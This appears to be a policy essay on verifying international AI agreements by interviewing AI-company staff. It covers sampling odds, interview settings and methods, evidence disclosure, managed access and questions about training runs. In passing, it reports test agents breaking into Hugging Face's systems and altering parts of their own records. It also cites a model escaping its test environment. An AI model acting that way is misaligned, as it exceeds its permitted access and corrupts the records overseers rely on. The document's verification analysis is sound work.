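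These checks are better at catching impostors than omissions, because interviewers can question an impostor but not someone missing from the list. Payroll and building-pass records would help find people who were left off, as would asking each interviewee whom they work with. It would also be worth asking about any well-known researcher who has stopped publishing and appears on no company's list.

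*Verification for International AI Governance* is much more pessimistic about relying on access to personnel. It considers a right to interview anyone in a designated group useful when the stakes are low, but severely limited when they are high. A state could keep witnesses away from inspectors, give the forbidden work only to loyal people, or privately threaten employees and their families. An agreement could require interviewees to tell the truth, but that alone would not be a reason to believe them. Even a state that did none of this could not prove it, because it has so many ways to influence its own people. It can explain convincingly what a particular team does, but can hardly show that no other team exists. The report therefore prefers tracking hardware, since counting all AI chips is much easier than counting everyone who might know a fact.

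Most of this is convincing for a small secret project that a government staffs from the beginning, but less so for a violation inside a large company whose employees joined before the agreement and were not chosen for loyalty to the state. The company would have to remove from the list everyone who knew too much, and those people's colleagues would know that they existed.

### How many interviews, and of whom

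Suppose a company has 500 relevant staff, 20 of whom know of a violation, and inspectors interview 50 people at random. The chance that the first interviewee doesn't know of the violation is 480/500. If the first doesn't know, the chance that the second doesn't either is 479/499, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives about 0.12, so the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of interviewing at least one person who knows of the violation.

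Someone who knows about the violation may keep quiet when interviewed. If each of the 20 has a 0.1 chance of being in the sample and a 0.1 chance of revealing the violation if interviewed, each has a 0.01 chance of exposing it. The chance of detection is then roughly 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. If only five people know, the inspectors still have a 41 per cent chance of meeting one of them, but the chance of detection falls to 5 per cent. Interviewing all 500 would raise the chance of detection to 88 per cent if 20 people know and 41 per cent if five do.

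Nobody has measured the chance that an AI employee would reveal a violation, so the 0.1 is only an assumption. It might be higher because, as Scher and colleagues note, people inside a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. Scher also wants world leaders to declare publicly that taking part is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. But he expects a legal ban to reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The people with doubts would presumably leave first, so those who stayed would be the most committed and the least likely to talk.

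#### When people are not independent

The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to reveal the violation. But the same security office may vet all 20, the same lawyer may coach them, and they may all fear the same punishment. Suppose that in one violation out of ten, everyone who knows would reveal it, while in the other nine nobody would. The average chance per person is still 0.1, but 50 random interviews would detect a violation known to 20 people only about 9 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.88). Interviewing all 500 would raise that to 10 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if the 20 decided independently.

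More interviews therefore do little good if one decision by the state has silenced everyone. Inspectors would gain more from interviewing people outside its control, such as former employees and foreign suppliers. Coaching is also risky for the state. If it rehearses a cover story with all 500 employees, the 480 who knew nothing will realise there is something to hide. If it coaches only the 20 who know, their answers may not match those of their colleagues.

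#### Random or targeted selection

Random selection wastes many interviews on people who could not know anything. Suppose the same company has a cluster operations team of 40. The figures below compare three ways of using 50 interviews, again assuming independence and a 0.1 chance that someone who knows will reveal it.

| Whom inspectors interview | Chance of detection if 8 of the 20 who know are in the operations team | Chance if none of them is |
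|---|---|---|
| 50 at random from all 500 | 18% | 18% |
| All 40 of the operations team, 10 at random from the rest | 58% | 4% |
| 25 at random from the operations team, 25 from the rest | 44% | 10% |

Targeting one team works very well if the inspectors guess correctly and badly otherwise. If the state can predict that they will target the operations team, it can also keep that team ignorant. Splitting the interviews across teams gives up some of the gain to avoid the worst result, and would be a reasonable rule for routine visits. If inspectors have a specific suspicion, they would have better grounds for concentrating on one team.

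Inspectors should draw the random names themselves, from the full list and shortly before the interviews. If the company learns the fifty names a month ahead, it has to coach only those fifty people. Scher offers another way to choose some of the interviewees. He would require high-risk organisations to periodically submit statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is active or planned. He thinks the statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. But inspectors could interview the signatories and ask how each had checked whether the statement was true.

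### The place and length of the interview

An engineer interviewed at her workplace can point to the machines she is talking about or look up a date she has forgotten. But her employer controls the building, may be able to listen, and can see whom the inspectors spend time with.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe investigating the incident over six days on OpenAI's premises, during which they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had asked to meet people who were investigating the incident,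 and used the conversations partly to understand how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them. This arrangement was good for getting a cooperative company to explain complicated records, but it did not test whether staff would reveal something their employer wanted to hide.

For whistleblowing, Baker and colleagues propose a building that the verifier secures, perhaps an office near the developer's own. They prefer visits to online contact because the state may have compromised an employee's computer. The agreement would require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly, for equally long visits, so that a long conversation would not identify an informant. The same rooms and rules would suit interviews. At companies such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, which have around 100,000 employees each, they would mostly limit the visits to the most relevant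 staff, and accept that this would miss some people who know of a violation.

Visits of equal length make it harder to follow up a promising answer. Inspectors could give everyone more time than most need. Fifty visits of 45 minutes take 37.5 hours, which three teams could manage in two days. If inspectors then wanted to see five people again, they could recall them along with fifteen others chosen at random. The employer would know that some of the twenty were of particular interest, but not which ones.

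This protects an individual, but not a group. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a state could threaten to punish everyone who might have talked, or convince them that its intelligence services would find the culprit. The report describes a theoretical extreme in which each visitor passes on a single bit of information, a yes or no, and both sides see only the combined result. That would protect secrets and informants well, but nobody could ask follow-up questions as they would in an interview.

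Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places, which could be in a third country. That would make eavesdropping harder and might allow someone in danger to stay there. But travel would limit the number of interviews, and a state could easily refuse to let its best researchers leave. A secured office nearby seems better for routine visits, with a neutral country reserved for the few people who need it.

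### Who else is in the room

If an official of the interviewee's own state sits in on the interview, the interviewee is likely to disclose less. Even an innocent employee may say less than she knows if her answers could affect her career. The official would also hear every question and answer, so after the first few interviews the government could prepare the remaining staff.

States nevertheless have good reasons to want someone present. An inspector from a rival country could ask an engineer about trade secrets, pressure her or try to recruit her as a spy. A state would also want its own account in case an inspector later misreported what the engineer said. Without such protection, it might not agree to interviews at all.

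Baker and colleagues offer an alternative that does not need an official in the room. The parties would agree on what inspectors may ask, and employees could tell their government afterwards if an inspector had improperly pressed them for secrets. This deters misconduct while keeping the conversation private. However, the government can also question an employee about the rest of the interview, and she may feel obliged to report what she said. She can still leave something out, which she could not do if an official had heard it.

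A private interview is the better default for finding violations, with the state's representative waiting outside in case of a dispute. The same arrangement should apply to every employee, even though letting each one choose whether to have an official present might seem fairer. A state could instruct all its employees to ask for an official, and anyone who refused would attract suspicion.

Company lawyers raise almost the same problem as officials. They work for the company, whose interests may conflict with the employee's, and will tell the company what she said. But the employee may need advice from her own lawyer before describing her part in forbidden work, since that work may be a crime. The agreement could let her choose an independent lawyer from a list that both sides had approved, and the lawyer would have a duty not to report to her employer or government.

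The choice of inspector affects how much supervision a state will demand. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise between national and international inspectors: a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews. An engineer's government might trust them more than it would trust its rival's officials, although it would know that the rival was paying them.

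#### Interpreters and recordings

An interpreter supplied by the state is another state representative in the room, and also controls what the inspectors hear. Inspectors should bring their own interpreters, who need to know the subject. If an interpreter translates "fine-tuning" as "training", a permitted adjustment to an existing model could sound like the forbidden training of a new one.

A recording lets a second interpreter check the first one's translation and helps settle disputes about what someone said. It can also frighten interviewees. A state that received a copy immediately could use it to coach people the inspectors had not yet interviewed, but if only the inspectors had a copy, the state would have to trust them not to edit it.

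*Verification for International AI Governance* describes cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to information without revealing it and can later reveal it in a way that shows nobody has changed it. The report suggests this for sensitive declarations, such as the locations of facilities, but it could also work for interviews. The inspectors would encrypt each recording and give the state a short digital fingerprint computed from it. If a dispute arose, an arbitrator could listen to the recording and check it against the fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the file. The state could not listen to the interview in the meantime.

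The parties also need a rule for what inspectors may publish. Wijk and colleagues let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report, but kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule for the reports inspectors send to other states, so that the inspected side could protect its secrets but inspectors could still disclose that an important finding had been removed.

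### Fewer people to interview

All these arrangements assume that many people take part in AI development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Google's AI systems now generate 75 per cent of its new code, which human developers then review, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, and engineers' quarterly output had increased eightfold, according to *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

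These figures may reflect higher output rather than fewer employees, but a state that wanted to keep a project secret could use the same tools to involve fewer engineers. If it needed 10 instead of 80, and each again had a 0.01 chance of exposing the project, the chance of detection would fall from 55 to 10 per cent. Writing code is only part of the work, so the actual reduction in staff might be smaller, but it would probably grow as agents took over more of the research.

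Even if AI can replace every AI engineer, Baker and colleagues expect that there will still be leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the use of the models. Inspectors should therefore gradually shift their interviews from researchers towards these groups. They would lose some information by doing so, because a maintenance worker can tell them that a building is full of running chips but probably not what the chips are computing.

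Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but anyone who did so would be another human witness.

### Can agents' records replace witnesses?

Agents leave records of their work that are in some respects better than human memory. After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and actions. No employee could have recalled what so many agents did over several days. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

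Inspectors would still have to check that they had received the right records, as well as met the right people. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the collection included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though gaps in the transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. This is a good method for an inspectorate to copy, but it worked because the message board provided a separate record to check the transcripts against.

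The records were also difficult to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators used other AI agents to analyse them. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and the investigators found the agents often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. Agents had also altered small parts of some records, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes from the incident that evidence should not depend only on records that agents can change.

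Common software for running agents does not yet provide anything better. *Right to History* (2026) examined several such systems and found that none produced a lasting record that outsiders could verify and that would show signs of tampering. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes attaching digital fingerprints of the agents' session logs to each change in a program's code, so that an inspector could check that a log was the original. According to the same paper, the European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but that duty does not automatically cover an agent that a developer used to build another product.

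Complete logs may also contain secrets that a developer could hardly give to a rival state's inspectors. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 real sessions with coding agents, found that raw logs routinely contained credentials such as passwords and access keys. Someone would have to remove these first, and the inspectors would need assurance that nothing else had been removed. The study also found that half of the evidence was in longer sessions, and that tools that kept only a limited history lost it.

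An AI agent's record may be most useful to interviewers for the names of the people behind the agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record connect each action to the request that started it, the permissions that applied and any decision the agent escalated. If an agent launched a large training job, inspectors could find out who requested and approved it and add them to the interview list. They could do this only with access to the agent's records, which they would not have for a secret data centre. They might first learn of such a site from the electrician who connected it to the grid.

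## How questions are worded, ordered and limited

Interviewers learn most when people talk freely and cannot predict the next question. A company with secrets would prefer its staff to give short answers to a short list of questions its lawyers have already read. Suppose an inspector asks an engineer to describe her work in March. She may mention that her team restarted a training job on a second cluster, which the inspector would not have thought to ask about. But the inspector may work for a rival government, and the engineer may also explain the discovery that made the restart worthwhile.

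### The open account

Psychologists who study investigative interviewing generally recommend starting with an open request, such as "Tell me about the work you did on this cluster in March", and letting the interviewee finish. The interviewer then asks specific questions about what she mentioned, moves on to what she left out, and brings in documents last. Each step reveals more of what the interviewer knows. If the interviewer opened with "Did you move jobs to the north building on 12 March?", the interviewee could repeat the building and the date without remembering either.

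The best-studied technique of this kind is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for cooperative witnesses. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the scene again, report everything, however trivial, and recount the events in a different order or from another person's viewpoint. In 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, the technique raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations over an ordinary interview, and the number of wrong details by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 81 per cent of people in an ordinary one. *The cognitive interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010), a review of 25 years of research, also found increases in both correct and wrong details.

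The share of correct details hardly changed, at 85 per cent with the technique and 82 per cent without it. Inspectors should therefore expect mistakes from people who are trying to help. If an engineer gives ten details, and each independently has an 85 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent, so about four in five honest engineers would contradict an accurate log on at least one detail.

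AI companies would object most to the instruction to report everything. An inspector could narrow it by asking the engineer for everything about when and where the work happened, on which machines and with whom, but telling her to leave out how the method works. The engineer would probably remember less, because she would have to check each sentence for secrets while trying to recall the events. But she could still describe, for example, a restart in March without explaining why it happened.

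### Timelines, sketches and separate interviews

People often remember more if they draw. In *Drawing to Remember*, an experiment with older eyewitnesses, those who sketched the scene while recalling it gave about 31 correct details on average, compared with about 25 for those who only pictured it and about 22 for those who did neither. The people who sketched also invented fewer details. The figures would differ for engineers, but the method suits them because they already draw diagrams at work. A technician could mark on a blank floor plan where she installed equipment, and a researcher could place jobs on a calendar. Companies would worry more about a drawing than a spoken answer because an inspector can take it away, so the parties might agree that it stays in the building.

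Inspectors should question people who worked on the same event separately, and have each draw a timeline before seeing anyone else's. Suppose two members of a team remember a run ending on 14 April and a third remembers 20 April. The third may be wrong, or may be thinking of another run. The inspector can then ask what was running between those dates, a question no one could have prepared in advance.

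Employees interviewed months after an event would have forgotten a good deal of detail. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* found that people who had given an early account, to a person or a chatbot, were more accurate in a later interview and invented fewer details than people who had not. An AI agreement could have a few employees write a short private account whenever a large training run ends. A state could dictate these accounts, but it would have to commit to a story before it knew what the inspectors would find.

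Inspectors cannot count on a second interview to make up for a poor first one. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment in which people recounted their activities twice, and the average number of details fell from about 31 to 23. People asked to tell their story backwards, a technique some investigators use to make lying harder, gave 21 details, compared with 32 in a structured interview. True accounts were only slightly more detailed than false ones, with 28 details against 25, so inspectors would learn little about an engineer's honesty from how much she said.

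### An interviewer who knows the engineering

An open-ended account helps only if the inspector recognises what matters in it. Suppose a researcher says, "We resumed from a checkpoint in April." A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, so an earlier job must have produced it. An inspector who understands this will ask when and where that job ran, and may find that the declaration covered only the computing done after April.

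Wasil and colleagues list the need for highly specialised knowledge among the main limitations of inspecting AI developers. The same knowledge makes an inspector a better spy, because someone who can ask a good question about a checkpoint can also understand an unguarded remark about a new training method. It would be better to have one expert in the room, and limit what she may ask and whom she may work for afterwards, than to keep her out and have her write the questions and read the transcripts. If she only read the transcripts, she would notice a mention of a checkpoint a day late, after the researcher had had time to discuss it with his employer.

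### When to show the records

Suppose a chip log shows a job on a cluster that the company says was idle. If an inspector asks a guilty manager what ran on the cluster that week before showing him the log, the manager may say "nothing", which is inconsistent with the log. A guilty manager who sees the log first can invent an explanation that fits it.

Psychologists have tested this mostly in experiments where some participants commit a mock crime and all of them then try to convince an interviewer that they are innocent. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) combined the results of such experiments. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and they did so more often when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually than when it was revealed early. According to the review, small studies may have inflated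 some of the effects, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

One method of gradual disclosure is to reveal evidence in order of increasing strength and precision. In an experiment with 195 participants and a mock theft, this approach brought out strong signs of deception. An inspector checking an AI agreement might first tell a site manager that there are reports of activity at the site in March. If the manager denies it, the inspector could mention the building's electricity use, and only then produce a log entry with the manager's account name on it. The manager can correct himself at each step, and an innocent one would probably do so.

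A 2024 experiment found that late disclosure produced more contradictions without affecting rapport. But it didn't lead suspects to provide more new information, which is usually what inspectors would need most.

Defence lawyers object that they cannot advise a client properly if the police hold back the evidence. An engineer who might face prosecution at home would have the same complaint. Inspectors could tell everyone at the start that they will check answers against records they hold, without saying which records. They should never pretend to have evidence, because a state that discovered one bluff would have a good reason to stop cooperating.

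### How far the laboratory results carry over

Memory techniques probably carry over better than techniques for catching liars. Picturing a room or drawing a timeline should help an honest engineer for the same reasons it helps an honest bystander. But the witnesses in these experiments usually recall one short, distinctive event, whereas an engineer may have started two hundred similar jobs in a quarter and can't be expected to remember the date of the ninetieth. It would be sensible to first ask what she remembers unaided, then let her consult her own notes, and only then show her the inspectors' records.

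The experiments on disclosing evidence differ more from an AI inspection. A mock thief prepares alone for a few minutes and doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has, whereas a state can prepare its staff for months and will have supplied many of the records itself. If the company handed over the chip logs in June, its manager will have read them before the interview in July, so the inspector gains nothing by waiting to show them. Late disclosure would work best with evidence that the state doesn't know the inspectors hold, such as a supplier's invoice or a colleague's timeline.

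Methods from controlled experiments need adapting before even police officers can use them in practice. *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, by Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues, therefore combined the research with the experience of homicide and robbery investigators. AI inspectors would also need to adapt the methods, perhaps by practising on volunteers at a company where some staff had agreed to hide a harmless training run.

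### Questioning without coercion

In 2021 a group of experts published principles on effective interviewing, known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture. They cover interviews of suspects and witnesses by police, intelligence and military officials. Under the principles, interviewers should build rapport, ask open questions and avoid presuming guilt. They should respect legal safeguards, including the right to remain silent and access to a lawyer and an interpreter. The principles do not legally bind states, but an AI agreement could adopt them.

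Research also supports them on practical grounds. Interviewers who presume guilt and press for a confession tend to get more false confessions, while those who focus on gathering information protect innocent people and still get confessions from guilty ones. The United Kingdom, Norway, New Zealand and Australia have changed their police methods accordingly. A false confession by an AI engineer could do far more damage than one in an ordinary criminal case, because it might lead a rival state to abandon the agreement.

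The right to silence is harder to reconcile with inspections, because an inspection is of little use if nobody has to answer. One solution would be to require the state to make the engineer available and allow her to speak, but let her decline any question without penalty. If many employees declined the same question, the inspectors would report that and ask the state to provide the information another way.

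The principles govern how an interviewer behaves, but in an AI inspection the more serious threat to an engineer would probably come from her own government, which may have warned her before the interview. A polite interviewer cannot remove that pressure, though open questions give the engineer some choice about what to mention.

### Open questions in proposals for AI

Wasil and colleagues cite a 2024 companion paper, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (by Wasil, Berglund and others), in support of both ways they would use interviews, to inspect developers and to keep in regular contact with employees. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which has the same lead author, suggests that the AI Safety Institute (since renamed) or CISA, the cybersecurity agency, could hold the official interviews it proposes. It notes that officials hold similar interviews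 in nuclear security and aviation.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* also explains why a government would want to ask more than a fixed list allows. The American reporting rules of the time required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities they noticed by accident during development. A question such as "Did any safety test show a dangerous ability?" has the same gap, because an engineer who had watched a model break out of its test environment during routine work could truthfully say no. She would probably describe the incident if an inspector asked whether she had seen the model do anything that worried her.

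In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's scientists disagree about whether a model's safeguards would survive its public release, and the executives side with the less worried group. Regular interviews could reveal that disagreement, whereas a written declaration would probably include only the executives' conclusion.

If the inspectors came from a rival state, the parties would have to decide in advance how far such a conversation may go.

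### Agreeing on the scope

Baker and colleagues would protect secrets by limiting interviews to questions within a narrow, agreed scope. They describe such limits in more detail for whistleblowers, who could give a general description of a possible violation and point to information worth investigating. Whistleblowers could hand over digital copies of models, data or code only through a system that keeps the contents confidential.

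The same boundary would suit interviews, but it does not cover the secrets people can reveal in conversation. The agreement therefore needs a further boundary between the facts of an event and the reasons a method works. An inspector could ask when and where a job ran, how many chips it used and who approved it, but not why the team chose a particular setting or what it learned from the result.

The parties should agree on topics and leave the inspectors some freedom over the wording. If they must agree on every question, they could approve more questions than any one interview will use. With forty approved questions and eight chosen at random for each person, a state would have to prepare every employee for all forty. This would restore some of the surprise, although a well-organised state could still prepare everyone. The inspectors would also need a small number of follow-up questions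 that nobody had approved word for word, because a list agreed in advance would not cover specific events such as a restart in March or a missing week in April.

#### One question in three versions

Suppose an agreement bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, as MIRI's draft treaty does. A team evades the limit by splitting a run into three jobs, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Each job uses 512 H100 chips for three days. If the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, each job takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and the three together take 1.6 × 10^23.

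| Version | Question | Likely result if the engineer answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "What did your team work on this spring, and what made the biggest difference?" | She describes a valuable training method and never mentions the size of the jobs |
| Workable | "Which jobs that changed a model's parameters did your team start or restart from March to May? For each, please give the dates, the building, the number of chips, and whether it started from another job's output." | She lists three linked jobs, and the inspectors can estimate the total |
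| Too narrow | "Did any post-training run exceed 10^23 FLOP?" | She says no, because none of the three jobs did |

The engineer who answers the narrow question may not be lying, since she may regard the three jobs as separate runs, perhaps on her manager's instructions. The workable question asks about things she did herself, which avoids the argument over what counts as a run. It also avoids the word "FLOP", because many engineers would know how many chips they had used but would need a calculator to convert that into operations.

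#### Yes-or-no answers and numbers

One-word answers can still reveal confidential information if inspectors ask enough questions. A single yes or no can distinguish at most two possibilities, but twenty can distinguish 2^20, or about a million. A rival who already had a good guess at how a company trained its model could confirm it through a series of harmless-looking questions. A protocol that limits the form of answers would therefore also have to limit how many questions inspectors may ask about the same subject, counted across all interviewees.

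Short answers also suit a state that wants to conceal something, because it is much easier to teach fifty people to say "no" than to teach them a timeline.

Numerical answers reveal more to inspectors, but also to rivals. If inspectors learn how much computing went into a model whose abilities are public, they can judge how efficient the company's methods are. The company might prefer to answer in ranges, but a range can be too wide to help. In the example above, suppose the engineer says only that each job used fewer than 1,000 chips for less than a week. One such job could have taken up to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the limit, so the inspectors would not know whether it was legal. The parties should choose ranges with the limit in mind. A company far below the limit could give a wide range and still show that it complied, and only a company close to the limit would have to be exact.

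### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while letting inspectors answer their question. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern.

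Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to AI by suggesting that inspectors get enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the developer is performing. This aim is clear for machines but harder to apply to people, because an engineer cannot block off part of her memory and may not know which of her remarks an expert would find valuable.

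The duty to offer an alternative may be the most useful part of a managed-access rule for interviews. If an engineer declined to explain why a run needed only half the expected computing, the company would have to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. It might repeat a short stretch of the run while they watched the power meter, or explain the method to a neutral engineer who would report only whether it accounted for the difference. The company could keep its secret by offering a good alternative, but refusing every alternative would give the inspectors reason to look further.

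### The supervised computer

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees who might know that a declaration is false read it on a personal computer under joint supervision. An engineer cannot correct a declaration she has never seen, but the company does not want inspectors to read it.

The company first loads the relevant material onto the computer, such as training code and a record of how it divided its computing among projects. The engineer then reads the parts that concern her own work. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard. The inspectors' representative can watch her review the material without learning what it contains, and the company's representative can make sure nobody copies it. The company's representative will also find it harder to intimidate her because he cannot see what she is reading.

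The inspectors may take only a digital fingerprint of the files (a cryptographic hash) from the computer. They compare it with the fingerprint of the declaration the company submitted elsewhere, to make sure the company has not shown its engineer an honest version and sent the inspectors a false one.

This works only if the inspectors can trust the computer. A machine the company had tampered with could show the engineer one file and produce the fingerprint of another, or secretly record what she did. The two sides would need to examine it together and keep it locked up between sessions. Another limitation is that a personal computer can hold code and records but usually not the parameters of a large model.

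An engineer may also accept a declaration too easily once she has read it. If it gives 3 March as the start of a run, she may agree, even though she would have said late February if asked first. Baker and colleagues mention an alternative in which employees supply information that should match the declaration. An interview could use both methods. The engineer would enter her own dates and chip numbers before the computer showed her the declared ones, then tell the inspectors privately whether any difference was too large for her to explain. If so, they would learn that something was wrong, and perhaps which item, without seeing the code.

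Baker and colleagues acknowledge that loyal staff could still lie. An engineer who sees only her own part of a false declaration may also find nothing wrong with it. The three-job evasion would pass this test if a different engineer ran each job and read only the entries about it. To catch it, the inspectors would have to let at least one person read the whole team's entries.

### Whole-lab inspection

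In August 2026 AI Frontiers rejected most of this caution and proposed whole-lab inspection, which would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to each other's frontier companies. Inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. They would work beside the staff and question them about their work, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. Because there would be so much material, they could use the company's AI agents, or other agents they trusted, to search it for possible violations.

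The proposal answers sceptics who think that an international slowdown must wait for technology that can verify compliance without exposing secrets. They argue that states would refuse inspections that leaked sensitive information, and that the privacy-preserving technology is not yet robust. A determined state might disguise its workloads by physically extracting cryptographic keys from chips or by using lasers to flip bits. AI Frontiers accepts that such technology would be desirable, but thinks that people with enough access could verify compliance now. Joint inspection might work for many years while engineers developed better technology.

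An inspector who has read a team's messages from March can ask an engineer directly about a restart mentioned in them, and can follow up if the answer is odd. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether a topic is relevant. Inspectors could also check fine distinctions that a list of yes-or-no questions would miss, such as whether a project aims at safety or at greater general ability.

#### Would the secrets leak anyway?

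AI Frontiers argues that openness would give away little because the secrets are already easy to steal. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state could bribe or coerce an insider, break into the company's network, or plant spyware in its hardware before delivery. If a state tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore use stolen methods to catch up.

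This is a fair criticism of anyone who compares inspections with perfect secrecy. But leaks are usually partial, and a thief may not understand a stolen file, while an inspector who can question its author gets an explanation. Theft also takes time and may fail, whereas whole-lab inspection would expose everything at once. Companies can also make leaks rarer. According to The Washington Times (2024), Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published and shared research because of concerns about how China would use it.

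The argument also weakens the case for inspectors, because if American and Chinese spies can learn nearly everything that happens inside each other's laboratories, they could detect most violations on their own. AI Frontiers could reply that an inspector's findings are easier to show to others than a spy's. That is true, but it would then have to explain why a state would give its rival access to secrets that the rival might otherwise have missed in exchange for more convincing evidence.

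A leak could also make the agreement easier to break. A state that learned a better training method from its rival could run a secret project on fewer chips. The theft of a model would be worse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which a foreign power, probably with an insider's help, steals the parameters of a model whose developer had paused work for lack of adequate safeguards, and then continues the work without those safeguards. Inspectors with read access to everything would know where the parameters were and how the company protected them. At the very least, whole-lab inspection should exclude the parameters, since inspectors don't need them to question people about their work.

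Political resistance may be the greatest obstacle. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The company then suspended access for every customer. A government that would not let a company's foreign staff use a model was unlikely to let Chinese officials read the model's code. AI Frontiers expects a domestic shock to change such attitudes. It might, but an agreement that depends on a shock cannot be ready before the shock happens.

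AI Frontiers compares its proposed inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors asked questions through escorts and did not need to learn how the warheads worked. The comparison supports letting rivals into sensitive buildings, but gives little support to letting them read engineers' messages and ask whatever they like. It better supports limiting their questions to an agreed list of topics.

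The parties could still allow free questioning in serious cases. Routine interviews could follow the agreed topics, with a few open questions about events. If the answers or the records gave inspectors good reason to suspect a violation, they could get wider access to the team concerned, including its messages and work logs, for a fixed period. A company would then risk exposing secrets only about the work that had raised suspicion, and it would have a strong reason to answer the routine questions well.

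## Questions about training runs and training data

Anyone can prepare a general description of how a company made its model, so inspectors need questions whose answers they can check. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying that companies and states obey rules on large-scale training by checking records of their training runs, which computer scientists already had a method for doing. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in their memory, and the developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints that someone else would need to repeat the run. Inspectors would take a snapshot from a chip, ask for the transcript of the run that produced it, and repeat small parts of that run to test whether the transcript was true. Governments would also monitor the chip supply,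 so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

Inspectors can compare the same transcript with what engineers say. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that data centres could start keeping a registry of transcripts within a year. They estimated that developing a way to repeat parts of a run would take one to five years, and developing a data centre secure enough for both sides to trust would take one to six. In the meantime, inspectors might have a detailed record of a run but no way to check it except by asking the people who were there.

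### What to ask about a run

The questions below are illustrative, since no agreement has adopted a list. They ask what happened, and leave out why the developer's methods work.

| Question | Records that could confirm or contradict the answer |
|---|---|
| When did the run start and finish, and on which cluster? | Scheduling logs; the times when the software saved checkpoints |
| When did it stop, and from which checkpoint did it resume? | The first and last step of each attempt; repair tickets |
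| Did it start from random parameters or from an existing model? | The first checkpoint and the random seed; the last checkpoint of the earlier run |
| How many parameters did the model have, and how many tokens did it process? | The size of a checkpoint file; the number of steps and the tokens in each |
| Which runs did your team abandon, and what became of their checkpoints? | Scheduling logs; storage logs, including deletions |
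| What ran on the same chips just before and just after? | Scheduling logs; the declarations for those jobs |
| Who requested the run, and who approved it? | Budget requests; approval messages; the account that launched the job |

Some of these records allow quick checks. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the extra data needed to resume training can make the checkpoint several times larger. If an engineer describes a model of that size but the checkpoints are only 40 gigabytes, either she is mistaken or the files belong to another model.

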